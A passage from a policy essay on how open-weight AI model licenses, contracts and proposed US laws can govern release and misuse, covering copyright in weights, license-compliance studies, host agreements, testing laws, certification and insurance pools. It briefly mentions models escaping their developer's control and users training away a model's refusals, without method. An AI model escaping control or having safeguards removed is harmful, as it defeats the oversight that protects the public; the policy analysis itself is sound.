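Copyright would be the strongest basis for a license because it can be enforced against anyone, including people who never agreed to the license. Anyone who breaks the license's conditions loses permission to copy the work, and copying it without permission infringes the copyright. An American appeals court confirmed in 2008 that open source licenses can work this way. This applies only to conditions on the permission itself, and a license's other promises are ordinary contract terms. BigCode therefore strengthened its license by making compliance with the use restrictions a condition of the permission.

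All this assumes that someone owns a copyright in the weights. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think probably nobody does in the United States. American copyright protects human authorship, and the US Copyright Office generally refuses to register a picture that an AI system makes from a prompt alone. It compares the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, since the user describes the picture and the system determines how to carry out the request. Training a model is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

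One objection to the argument that copyright doesn't protect model weights is that courts protect compiled software, which people can't read either. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the compiled file still carries the programmer's expression, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This answer is persuasive, but engineers make many more decisions in training a model than a user makes in writing a prompt, and a court could still take those decisions into account.

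Developers have other arguments that copyright protects their models, but all of them are weak. They could call the weights a compilation of the training data, but they rarely own that data, and gathering whatever is on the internet involves little creative selection. They could claim that the model stores works they do own. But authors and publishers who sue AI companies also argue that models contain copies, so a developer would be unlikely to want to prove that point. The software that runs a model is probably protected, but users can run the same weights with different software.

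Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, as Chae and colleagues noted in 2026. Well-known rulings from 2025, such as Kadrey v. Meta, concern whether developers may train on other people's work, which is a separate matter. In 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted its first Llama model, but it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

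### What contract law offers instead

A contract requires agreement. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must click to accept the terms, and American courts usually enforce such agreements. Chae and colleagues point out that courts are more skeptical of terms behind a link that users had no reason to notice. This is a problem for developers who put a use policy on their website but leave it out of the model's documentation. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues sampled, only 21.2% had documentation that referred to such a policy.

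A valid agreement can still be unenforceable in the United States because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that assert essentially the same rights as copyright. This can happen even when the material isn't protected by copyright, because Congress deliberately left some material free for everyone to use.

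Appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), one court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. In 2022 another court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions, but Genius did not own the lyrics. A developer that tried to stop competitors from training on its model's answers would be in almost the same position as Genius.

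In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), the social media company X sued a business that collected and sold public posts. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that X could not use standard terms, imposed on hundreds of millions of people, to create a private copyright system. He distinguished these terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. A public model license looks much like X's terms, while a signed agreement between a developer and a cloud company looks like a negotiated contract.

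Henderson and Lemley expect different terms to fare differently:

| Term | Prospects as a contract claim in the United States |
|---|---|
| No training of competing models | Poor. It resembles control over copying, and it may violate competition law |
| No commercial use | Good in courts that follow ProCD, doubtful in others |
| No harmful use | Better for specific bans that have little to do with copying, such as one on impersonating real people |
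| Payment for use | Good in most courts, though Alsup counted X's wish for payment against it |

K3's license is hard to place in this table because it requires large hosts to make a separate agreement but sets no price. A court could see that requirement as either a demand for payment or a power to exclude competitors. Once a host signs an agreement that sets a price, little doubt remains about which it is.

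Laws against hacking probably don't help developers enforce license conditions. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people who have lawful access to a computer do not commit the federal hacking offense merely by misusing that access. A developer that publishes its weights has given recipients access to the whole model, so someone who trains away its refusals has probably not committed that offense.

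Developers also have a reason to avoid court. Many trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that such terms are binding would help those websites sue them. Henderson and Lemley suggest this may explain why Google has not acted against companies that collect videos from YouTube.

Henderson and Lemley see some benefits in terms that are hard to enforce. Researchers remain free to examine models, and competitors remain free to build on them. They would also rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer ways to prevent harm. Private terms can also ban some hateful or false speech that the US Constitution prevents lawmakers from banning, which is an advantage or a danger depending on how much one trusts the developer.

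### How terms get lost

Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. People regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the developer's terms. A flow-down clause requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on its terms. It lets the developer sue whoever failed to do so, if the developer can find them, but it does not bind the next recipient.

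Hosting also makes license conditions harder to enforce, because a company can build a product on a model without downloading it. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn found the base model's name within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed it. Cursor then confirmed the finding. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*).

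K2.5's license, like K2's, required large products to display the model's name. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, more than eight times the license's revenue threshold. Moonshot employees at first called Cursor's omission of the name a violation, then deleted their posts. The company's official account instead congratulated Cursor and said it used K2.5 through the host Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison 2026).

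It remains unclear whether Cursor broke any terms. Moonshot's public license applies to people who take the weights under it, but Moonshot can agree on different terms with a particular host, and the host makes its own contract with each customer. Moonshot may have waived the display rule as part of the partnership. If it did not, Fireworks may have had to pass the rule on to Cursor, which Moonshot did not address in its statement. The programmers who used Composer 2 were one step further from Moonshot and had no reason to look for a Kimi license.

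Public rules apply whatever Cursor agreed with Fireworks. The EU treats a modifier as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. If Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model, which is far above that threshold.

### How often license terms disappear

Fynn could identify the model because Cursor had left the model's name in its network traffic, which a simple change would have hidden. Most breaches leave even less evidence, but researchers can count how often license terms are dropped from public files.

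For *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues collected records of 1.6 million models and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for programs that named one of these models. They then analyzed each program's structure to confirm that it loaded the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left about 136,000 software projects. They used a scanning tool to identify each project's licenses and a table of rules to determine whether those licenses conflicted with the model's.

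Licenses conflicted in 128,568 (35.5%) of 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 109,214 of these conflicts, the model had an AI-specific license and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with an AI-specific license also had an AI-specific license. The equivalent figure for copyleft licenses was higher, at 25.3%.

The overall rate depends heavily on how one reads AI-specific licenses. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the EU's compatibility rules, which were designed for conventional software, to the same links, only 3.2% conflicted. Without the dominant pattern, their method would find conflicts in 5.3%. They argue that AI licenses often require an application to include the model's terms, even if the application's code has a different license. That is convincing for an application that contains the model. But a program that names a model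 on Hugging Face may download it only when someone runs the program. In that case the programmer distributes no weights, and the user gets them from a site that normally displays the license. The study is therefore better evidence that applications fail to mention the terms than that 35.5% of them violate them.

License terms also change as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found a general drift from commercial and restrictive licenses toward permissive and copyleft ones. The researchers ranked the licenses so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier license to a later one. Seven of the first eight were Gemma, Llama or RAIL licenses, so people who modified models tended to move away from licenses that restrict use. The researchers infer that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

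*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) later audited compliance with the lightest duty in any license, which is to keep the license text and the copyright notice. It examined 28,724 chains that led from a data set through a model to an application, all with permissive labels. Of the models, 95.8% lacked the full license text and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the applications, 74.2% had both. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice.

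Jewitt and colleagues warn that the license may not cover reuse without these documents. A court might excuse the omission, since anyone can look up the MIT license and a developer who chooses that label plainly means to share. The habit of leaving the documents out is more worrying than the legal risk. Most people in these chains did not even copy a text file, so they are unlikely to repeat a safety test just because a license requires it.

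### Tools for tracking compliance

Software can correct some of these mistakes. In their first study, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype called LicenseRec, which compares the licenses of a model and an application and suggests alternatives. It found a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. In some of the remaining cases, the developer would have to choose another model. The tool depends on correct license labels and does not check how anyone uses the project.

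Conduct is much harder to track. In a 2025 paper that calls for tools to track it, McDuff and colleagues describe three existing ways to monitor open source code: automatic scanning, manual review and reports from the community. Scanning can find code that comes with a RAIL but is much less likely to show whether someone uses that code to harass people. McDuff and colleagues propose public channels for complaints, modeled on a question-and-answer site where programmers already discuss suspected license violations. They also suggest fingerprinting, which identifies the model a product contains, and watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in a model's output.

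A reliable fingerprint would have revealed Composer 2's origin even if Cursor had removed the name, but it would not have shown what Cursor's customers did with the product. A watermark can link a fake news article to a model only if the watermark is still in the text, and people who run their own copy of the model can often turn off the software that adds it. Neither method detects private use that produces nothing public.

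McDuff and colleagues expect that some developers will give up on detecting violations and deliberately make their models perform badly in forbidden areas. This avoids lawsuits, but it also hinders legitimate users, and others may be able to restore the ability with further training.

### Remedies after the damage

Meta's license for Llama forbids military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to show how little such terms can do. Even if Meta could prove the breach, it could end the license, but the files would keep working. It could also sue for damages, but these normally compensate a party for its losses, and Meta would struggle to show that it had lost any money because it had given the model away. An American judgment would be almost impossible to collect from a foreign military.

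The people who suffer a loss usually have no claim under the license. If the license in the hospital network case forbade unlawful use, the user clearly broke that rule. But the developer lost nothing, and the hospital, which lost its appointment system, was not a party to the license. The developer could give victims a right to sue under the license, or set a fixed sum that the user owes for each breach. However, American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant to punish rather than to estimate the loss.

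Neither change would help much after a catastrophe, because whoever caused it could probably pay only a tiny part of the loss. The threat of a lawsuit also would not deter someone already risking life in prison.

Cutting off access works better because it can stop harm while it is happening. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI didn't need a court to do this because the bot ran on its service. California's AI Transparency Act relies on the same remedy. Providers must build hidden labels into AI-generated content, and their contracts must require licensees to keep the labeling function. A provider that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Revocation ends a customer's access to a closed service, but someone who has the weights can still run the model without permission.

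### Why large hosts are easier to hold to terms

A developer has a much better chance of enforcing its conditions against a large host. A cloud company has to advertise the models it sells, so the developer can easily find out that the company offers its model. The company also has money and wants to keep its reputation with business customers. There are few such companies, so a developer can negotiate a signed agreement with each.

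The difference is large because a weakness at one step carries through to the end. Suppose a user and a host each commit a breach that ought to cost them $1 million. With invented probabilities, the comparison might look like this:

| Step | Anonymous user breaks a use restriction | Large host withholds a payment |
|---|---|---|
| A court would uphold the term | 50% | 90% |
| The term binds this party | 50% | 100% |
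| The developer discovers the breach | 5% | 80% |
| Share of the money the developer can collect | 10% | 90% |
| Expected cost of the breach | $1,250 | $648,000 |

If legislators removed every doubt about copyright and contract, the first two figures for the user would rise to 100%. The expected cost would still be only $5,000, because the developer would rarely discover the breach and could collect little. Better law alone would therefore do little to make restrictions on use effective against anonymous users.

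How easily a condition can be enforced also depends on the kind of duty it imposes. To prove that someone broke a ban on disinformation, a developer has to know what they wrote and why. Payment is easier to check, because the developer can see whether it is late and an auditor can compare the amount with the host's sales. A duty to report serious incidents falls in between. The developer can see whether a report has arrived, but may need an audit or a customer complaint to learn that the host left something out. Reporting also has little to do with copying, so a court would have less reason to treat the duty as disguised copyright.

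If nobody owns the weights, a cloud company could take a copy from someone who had removed the terms and sell access without signing an agreement. The risk of losing a lawsuit discourages this, but the benefits Moonshot offers its partners probably matter more. These include technical help and early access to the next model, and Moonshot can withdraw both without going to court. A developer would lose most of this influence if nobody wanted its next model.

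Duties on hosts also don't reach people who don't need a host. Few attackers could run a model as large as K3, but many could run a smaller one, and a determined attacker could rent bare servers or find a careless host abroad. Terms for large hosts can reduce everyday misuse by their customers and produce money and information, but they offer little protection against a well-funded group with its own computers.

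Finally, the developer decides which terms to enforce. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce terms that protect them from competitors long before they enforce terms that protect the public. A developer that earns 30% of a host's sales has little incentive to cut the host off over a missing incident report. The agreement could address this by requiring the host to send its reports to an independent body as well, and by giving that body the right to audit the host and demand compliance.

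### A transaction that governments can regulate

A contract that lets a developer control a host also gives governments a way to intervene. Interconnected pointed this out when Moonshot published K3's weights in July 2026. Until then, an American host could download a Chinese model and sell access to it without dealing with the developer. Peter Harrell, a trade controls expert and former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the US government prohibit this, because they could treat the download as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of the government's powers.

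K3's license requires most commercial hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement is a transaction. The US Department of Commerce can block certain technology transactions with companies from countries it considers foreign adversaries, though it has seldom used this power. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host that paid Moonshot a share of revenue would be doing business with a sanctioned company.

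Governments can also apply pressure when there is no contract to regulate. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Cursor's maker planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor had built Composer 2 on K2.5, which Moonshot released before it began requiring agreements with hosts, so that requirement cannot fully explain the plan.

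The clause increases the legal risk and could make conditional release less likely. A government that wanted hosts to test models or report incidents could use these contracts to require it, but it could just as easily forbid the contracts. A Chinese developer that fears losing its American hosts can reduce that risk by returning to the MIT license, which doesn't require hosts to sign a contract.

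## When a government issues the license

A government can forbid the release of AI models that do not meet its conditions, instead of working through a developer's contracts. The United States had no general law of this kind in early December 2026, but AI companies, members of Congress and think tanks proposed several that year. Some would make release depend on safety tests, and others would give developers legal protection in return for safety work or open weights. US nuclear law is a precedent for another arrangement, compulsory insurance with a shared pool.

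### What public authority adds

A law also binds people who never accepted a release license. In the hospital network case, it would cover a host that took the modified model from a site that posted it without the license terms, as well as the modifier, the product builder and the user, if they are within the government's jurisdiction.

A regulator can demand documents and send inspectors, whereas a developer has to negotiate a right to audit before it hands over the model. A regulator can often suspend a company's permission before a court has ruled on who caused a loss. It can also fine a company without having lost any money itself.

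Like license terms, these powers work best against large, visible companies. A regulator can order every host in its country to remove a model, but it cannot recall private copies. A government license is therefore most powerful just before publication, when the developer still controls every copy.

### License, registration, certification and safe harbor

People often call any official approval a license, but the consequences of going without it vary:

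| Arrangement | How it works | Without it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | An authority judges an applicant and grants permission | The activity is illegal | The export license that the US government required for two Claude models in June 2026 |
| Registration | A company identifies itself to an authority, which does not judge its quality | The company breaks the law, however good its work | Evaluators under a bill that Anthropic drafted |
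| Certification | A qualified body confirms that a company meets a standard | The activity may still be legal | Dean Ball's plan for private certifiers |
| Safe harbor | A company that meets certain conditions gains protection from certain legal claims | The activity is still legal, but the claims remain possible | The Manhattan Institute's plan for open weights |

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require licenses for the organizations that evaluate the largest AI developers, but not for the developers themselves.

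### The law at the end of 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes these as transparency laws. Developers must disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before releasing a model. The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not require approval before release either. The California and New York laws impose duties only on developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In the hospital case, neither law would require anything of a company that only hosted the model or built the product.

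Federal legislation has largely stalled (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). In its place, the White House set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers through Executive Order 14409. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress). A Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would go further by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release (King & Spalding, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*).

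On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The Institute for Law & AI calls the order a de facto licensing regime and considers it a reason for Congress to pass a proper framework.

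Anthropic was able to comply because the models ran on its own service. A developer of open weights knows even less about who downloads them, so the same order would have prevented any release if it came before publication, and would have had almost no effect if it came after.

### Permission that depends on tests

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to airplanes, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed. Aviation regulators require tests and can ground an aircraft that fails them. Amodei wants similar tests for models above a compute threshold and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

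A framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results, report on their overall risks every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review those reports.

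A government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a required review were missing or inadequate, or if the review found a significant risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use. The framework leaves legislators to decide whether the agency could act alone or would have to go to court.

In October, Politico obtained a bill based on this framework that Anthropic had quietly circulated in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator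 that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

The department would then have to persuade a federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the bill unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act:

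| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a license from the Commerce Department | Register with the department and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | The department sets and updates them | The department has no power to set them |
| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overridden | Largely overridden; states also could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
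| Status | Introduced in July 2026 | A discussion draft, which Anthropic has promised to revise |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The June order gave the company good reason to worry about such abuse. Cimino accepted that the bar for using the power must not be so high that the government never uses it, and said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws.

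In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterward. This argument is particularly strong for open weights, because an order issued after release cannot retrieve them. A court procedure could protect the public from a dangerous open-weight release only if the government learned of it in advance. The Secure AI Act's 21 days of access might therefore offer more protection in this case than a broader power to block.

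The word "imminent" causes a similar problem. A published model may become dangerous only months later, when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. A judge could reasonably find that such a danger was not imminent on the day of release, the last day an order would be effective.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a stronger law:

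- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would undergo testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
- A "speed limit" would delay the use of a new model to build the next one.
- The government would help control the pace of frontier development.

The proposed delay is 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay for its own models. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, a clear change from the October bill. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

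### What a testing law would ask of open-weight developers

Anthropic's framework does not mention open weights in its duties for developers. The duties would apply to any developer above the thresholds, and most of the work before release would be the same whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. For example, an evaluator inside the company can examine the model in either case.

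Under the framework, the agency can act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its active safeguards. Suppose two developers have equally capable models that could help plan a cyberattack. One offers its model through a service with filters and account checks, and the evaluator finds the remaining risk acceptable. The other wants to publish the weights, so the evaluator has to assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and finds the risk unacceptable. A law could therefore block the publication of weights without ever mentioning open weights, while allowing a similar model on a hosted service.

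The framework also calls for holding equally capable models to the same standards. An open-weight developer could argue that this entitles its model to the same approval as an equally capable one. The regulator could answer that it applied the same risk limit to both models and that only the other model stayed below it. The regulator's position is more convincing because the test is meant to prevent harm. But the law should make this choice explicit, since the choice could determine whether anyone may publish a leading model.

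The FRONTIER Act addresses publication more directly. Its definition of "substantial modification", which can require a new risk assessment, includes the release of weights as an example. A developer that had offered a model only through an API could not simply rely on its earlier assessment when it published the weights.

The act also addresses part of the moving baseline in DeepSeek's policy. A developer may generally disregard the danger of information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's published model gives them too. However, another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that help from a rival's published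 model is publicly available.

Reporting duties are harder to adapt. Under the FRONTIER Act, a critical safety incident includes unauthorized modification of a model's weights. A developer that publishes under the MIT license authorizes every modification, so removing the model's safeguards is not an incident of this type. If the license forbids removing them, each removal could count as an incident. On a literal reading, a developer with a stricter license would have more to report, although it would rarely learn of the changes. Congress could fix this by limiting the duty to copies the developer holds and to serious harm it learns about.

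Amodei's speed limit would also have less effect on open-weight models. It would stop a developer from immediately using a new model to build a better one. But if the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can use the model that way from the first day, unless the law also delays publication or imposes the same wait on every large developer that uses the model.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

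Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government commission should license several private organizations to set safety standards. A developer could voluntarily choose one, adopt its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer for damages.

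A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and a certifier could withdraw it from a developer that stopped complying. The protection would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control and harmed people without any customer's involvement. If the commission revoked a certifier's license for negligence, every developer that relied on that certifier would lose protection. That would give developers a reason to avoid a careless certifier, but only if they thought the commission would punish one.

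Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which do not compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is stronger for a general-purpose model than for one trained to break into networks. It is also a better argument for protecting developers that take reasonable care than for protecting all certified developers, because a certified developer can still be careless without being grossly negligent.

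Competing certifiers may respond to new technology faster than a government agency. Ball cites the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies as a precedent, where every listed company must hire an approved adviser to confirm that it follows the rules. Ball also wants certifiers to assess companies rather than individual models, because any definition of the most advanced model soon goes out of date.

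The offer works only if developers fear lawsuits. Suppose certification costs $10 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $30 million a year to victims of misuse gains $20 million by joining. But if courts seldom hold developers liable for what customers do, the developer might expect to pay only $2 million, and would be better off without certification. The developers most worth attracting may be those that expect to escape lawsuits because they are abroad or have little money.

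The protection could be especially valuable to open-weight developers, who can be sued over misuse that they cannot see or stop. In the hospital case, the hospital could not sue a certified developer over the user's unlawful scan. It could still sue the user, and perhaps the product builder, but either might be unable to pay. Ball acknowledges that legislators could reduce or remove the protection for large losses, perhaps those above $500 million. A hospital that lost $10 million would still have no claim against the developer. Requiring developers or certifiers to pay into a compensation fund would fill that gap more directly.

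Amodei rejects the exchange. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the November outline in which he argues that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability, and that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care. Ball's plan gives developers more certainty, while Amodei's leaves them with a reason to fix dangers that the official standards missed. That incentive seems more important than certainty, at least for severe harm, because nobody yet knows how to write complete safety standards.

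### Open weights in exchange for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a different exchange. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies could use them to raise prices or exclude rivals. AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbor from these restrictions so they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers.

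Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, companies that used this safe harbor would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The public would get these models in return for letting powerful competitors work together, and American businesses would have an alternative to Chinese models.

The schedule matters because a business that builds on open weights needs to know whether better ones will follow. The Manhattan Institute argues that American companies publish models only occasionally, so developers turn to Qwen and DeepSeek. Regular releases would also let hosts compete to sell the models, which would push prices toward the cost of computing. But if the license required every large host to get the developer's permission, as Kimi K3's does, the developer could keep prices up.

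Tests would create different incentives here than under Amodei's proposals. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but one that wants the antitrust protection while keeping its weights private has a reason to look for a strict one. If it kept the protection whenever a model failed, it could cooperate with its rivals without publishing anything useful. The law could prevent this by letting the government assign the evaluators and by requiring the company to offer an older or smaller model in place of one that fails.

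Even with those rules, a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to finish on time. The release should be postponed if they need more time, because a dangerous release can't be undone and a delay is only inconvenient. Postponements would make releases less predictable, but an older model that outsiders have already studied through an API should be easier to assess.

In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) calls for a much simpler rule that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold argues that this would slow the leading companies down and spread their power more widely. But a company could avoid the rule by using its best models only internally, and a company that sold a dangerous model behind strong filters would have to publish the model without them. The Manhattan Institute's version would at least allow a test to prevent such a release.

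### Compulsory insurance and a shared pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a similar problem in nuclear power, where accidents are rare but could cost more than a company can pay. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would not cover the whole risk. The act requires insurance, makes the industry share the cost of a large accident, and limits what companies must pay in total. In 2024, Congress extended it to the end of 2065.

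For a large commercial reactor, compensation comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The site's insurer | $500 million per site |
| Shared pool | The operators of all large commercial reactors | About $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus up to 5% for remaining claims and legal costs |
| Anything more | Congress decides how to provide compensation | No fixed amount |

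Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident whose cost exceeds the primary insurance, and they pay no more than about $24.7 million per reactor in any year. With 95 reactors in the pool, the first two layers together provide about $16.3 billion.

Suppose an accident causes $6 billion in damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $5.5 billion comes to about $58 million for each of the 95 reactors. Their operators would take three years to pay it at the yearly limit. American operators have never had to use the second layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the primary insurance.

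Two features of nuclear insurance would be useful for AI. It covers anyone who is liable for an accident, including equipment suppliers, so victims do not have to work out which company has enough money. Operators also share the cost of an accident, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry created an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares their performance.

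The shared pool would be far smaller for AI. If ten developers each owed up to $158 million, and the responsible developer had $500 million of primary insurance, the total would be $2.08 billion, or about a third of the $6 billion loss. Congress could raise the contributions, but then one accident might threaten several developers. Congress could also add large hosts to the pool, which would bring in more money and include companies that control customers' access.

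AI losses are also less independent of one another than losses from reactor accidents. One flaw in a popular model could cause failures at thousands of companies in the same week, so insurers could not count on good results for some customers to balance bad results for others. Some harm would be hard to trace. Investigators can usually identify the reactor that released radiation, but they may not know which model wrote a piece of malicious code. A lack of past accidents is a weaker objection, since insurers also had little experience with reactors in 1957.

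Open weights are the hardest case. A reactor stays at a known site with a licensed operator, and a regulator can shut down other reactors of the same design after an accident. A published model may have thousands of unknown operators. Charging the developer for everything those operators do would make it insure people it cannot supervise. Charging only hosts would leave out private copies. A pool could still compensate victims of an attack that used a private copy if lawmakers chose to cover them, but the companies in the pool could do little to prevent such attacks.

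The limit on payments is controversial even for nuclear power, where critics see it as a subsidy because companies do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. A similar limit for AI would give companies less reason to prevent the accidents that worry legislators most. A pool therefore works better alongside safety tests than in place of them.

### Small developers and regulatory capture

A common objection to government licensing is that only large companies can afford it. A testing program that costs $10 million a year takes 0.2% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $5 billion, but 20% if it is $50 million. In a separate draft statute, Ball similarly warns that inconsistent state rules burden startups and open-source communities in particular.

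The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act answer most of this objection. A developer needs a review by a licensed evaluator only if, over three years, its revenue exceeds $5 billion and it spends at least $10 billion on developing AI. Lighter duties, such as publishing a safety framework and paying for a yearly audit, begin at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. Hobbyists, universities and most startups would be exempt from both.

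But a developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that gives away its weights may earn little from a very powerful model, and cheaper training methods could keep its spending below the limit. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse by letting the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability threshold as the cost of training a dangerous model falls. This would cover more of the developers whose models are dangerous, although some might need public money to pay for the tests.

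Large companies can also influence the rules themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the section of OpenAI's plan on overriding state laws is much more complete than the sections on measuring risk, setting thresholds and choosing assessors. Anthropic faces opposite accusations. Some AI researchers suspect that its warnings about Chinese companies copying its models are meant to get Chinese open weights banned. Mowshowitz suspects that the company limited the power to block models in its October bill to protect its own business.

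These accusations concern motives and do not show that either policy is wrong, since a company can profit from a good rule. But they are a reason to prefer rules that apply equally to the companies that proposed them, and to let someone other than those companies choose the evaluators.

Ball argues that many interests would lobby a single powerful regulator, including professions that want the law to require a human expert to check an AI system's work. Several private certifiers would be harder to capture this way, but companies could choose the most lenient one. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, expects the self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's bill to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

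One possible remedy, from Anthropic's own framework, is for the government to rate evaluators and randomly assign good ones to developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its license if models it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that a government audit office would report annually on whether evaluators remained independent of the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let private evaluators take over gradually, but only with government approval and with the government still able to act when they fail.

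### Models from abroad and the limits of export controls

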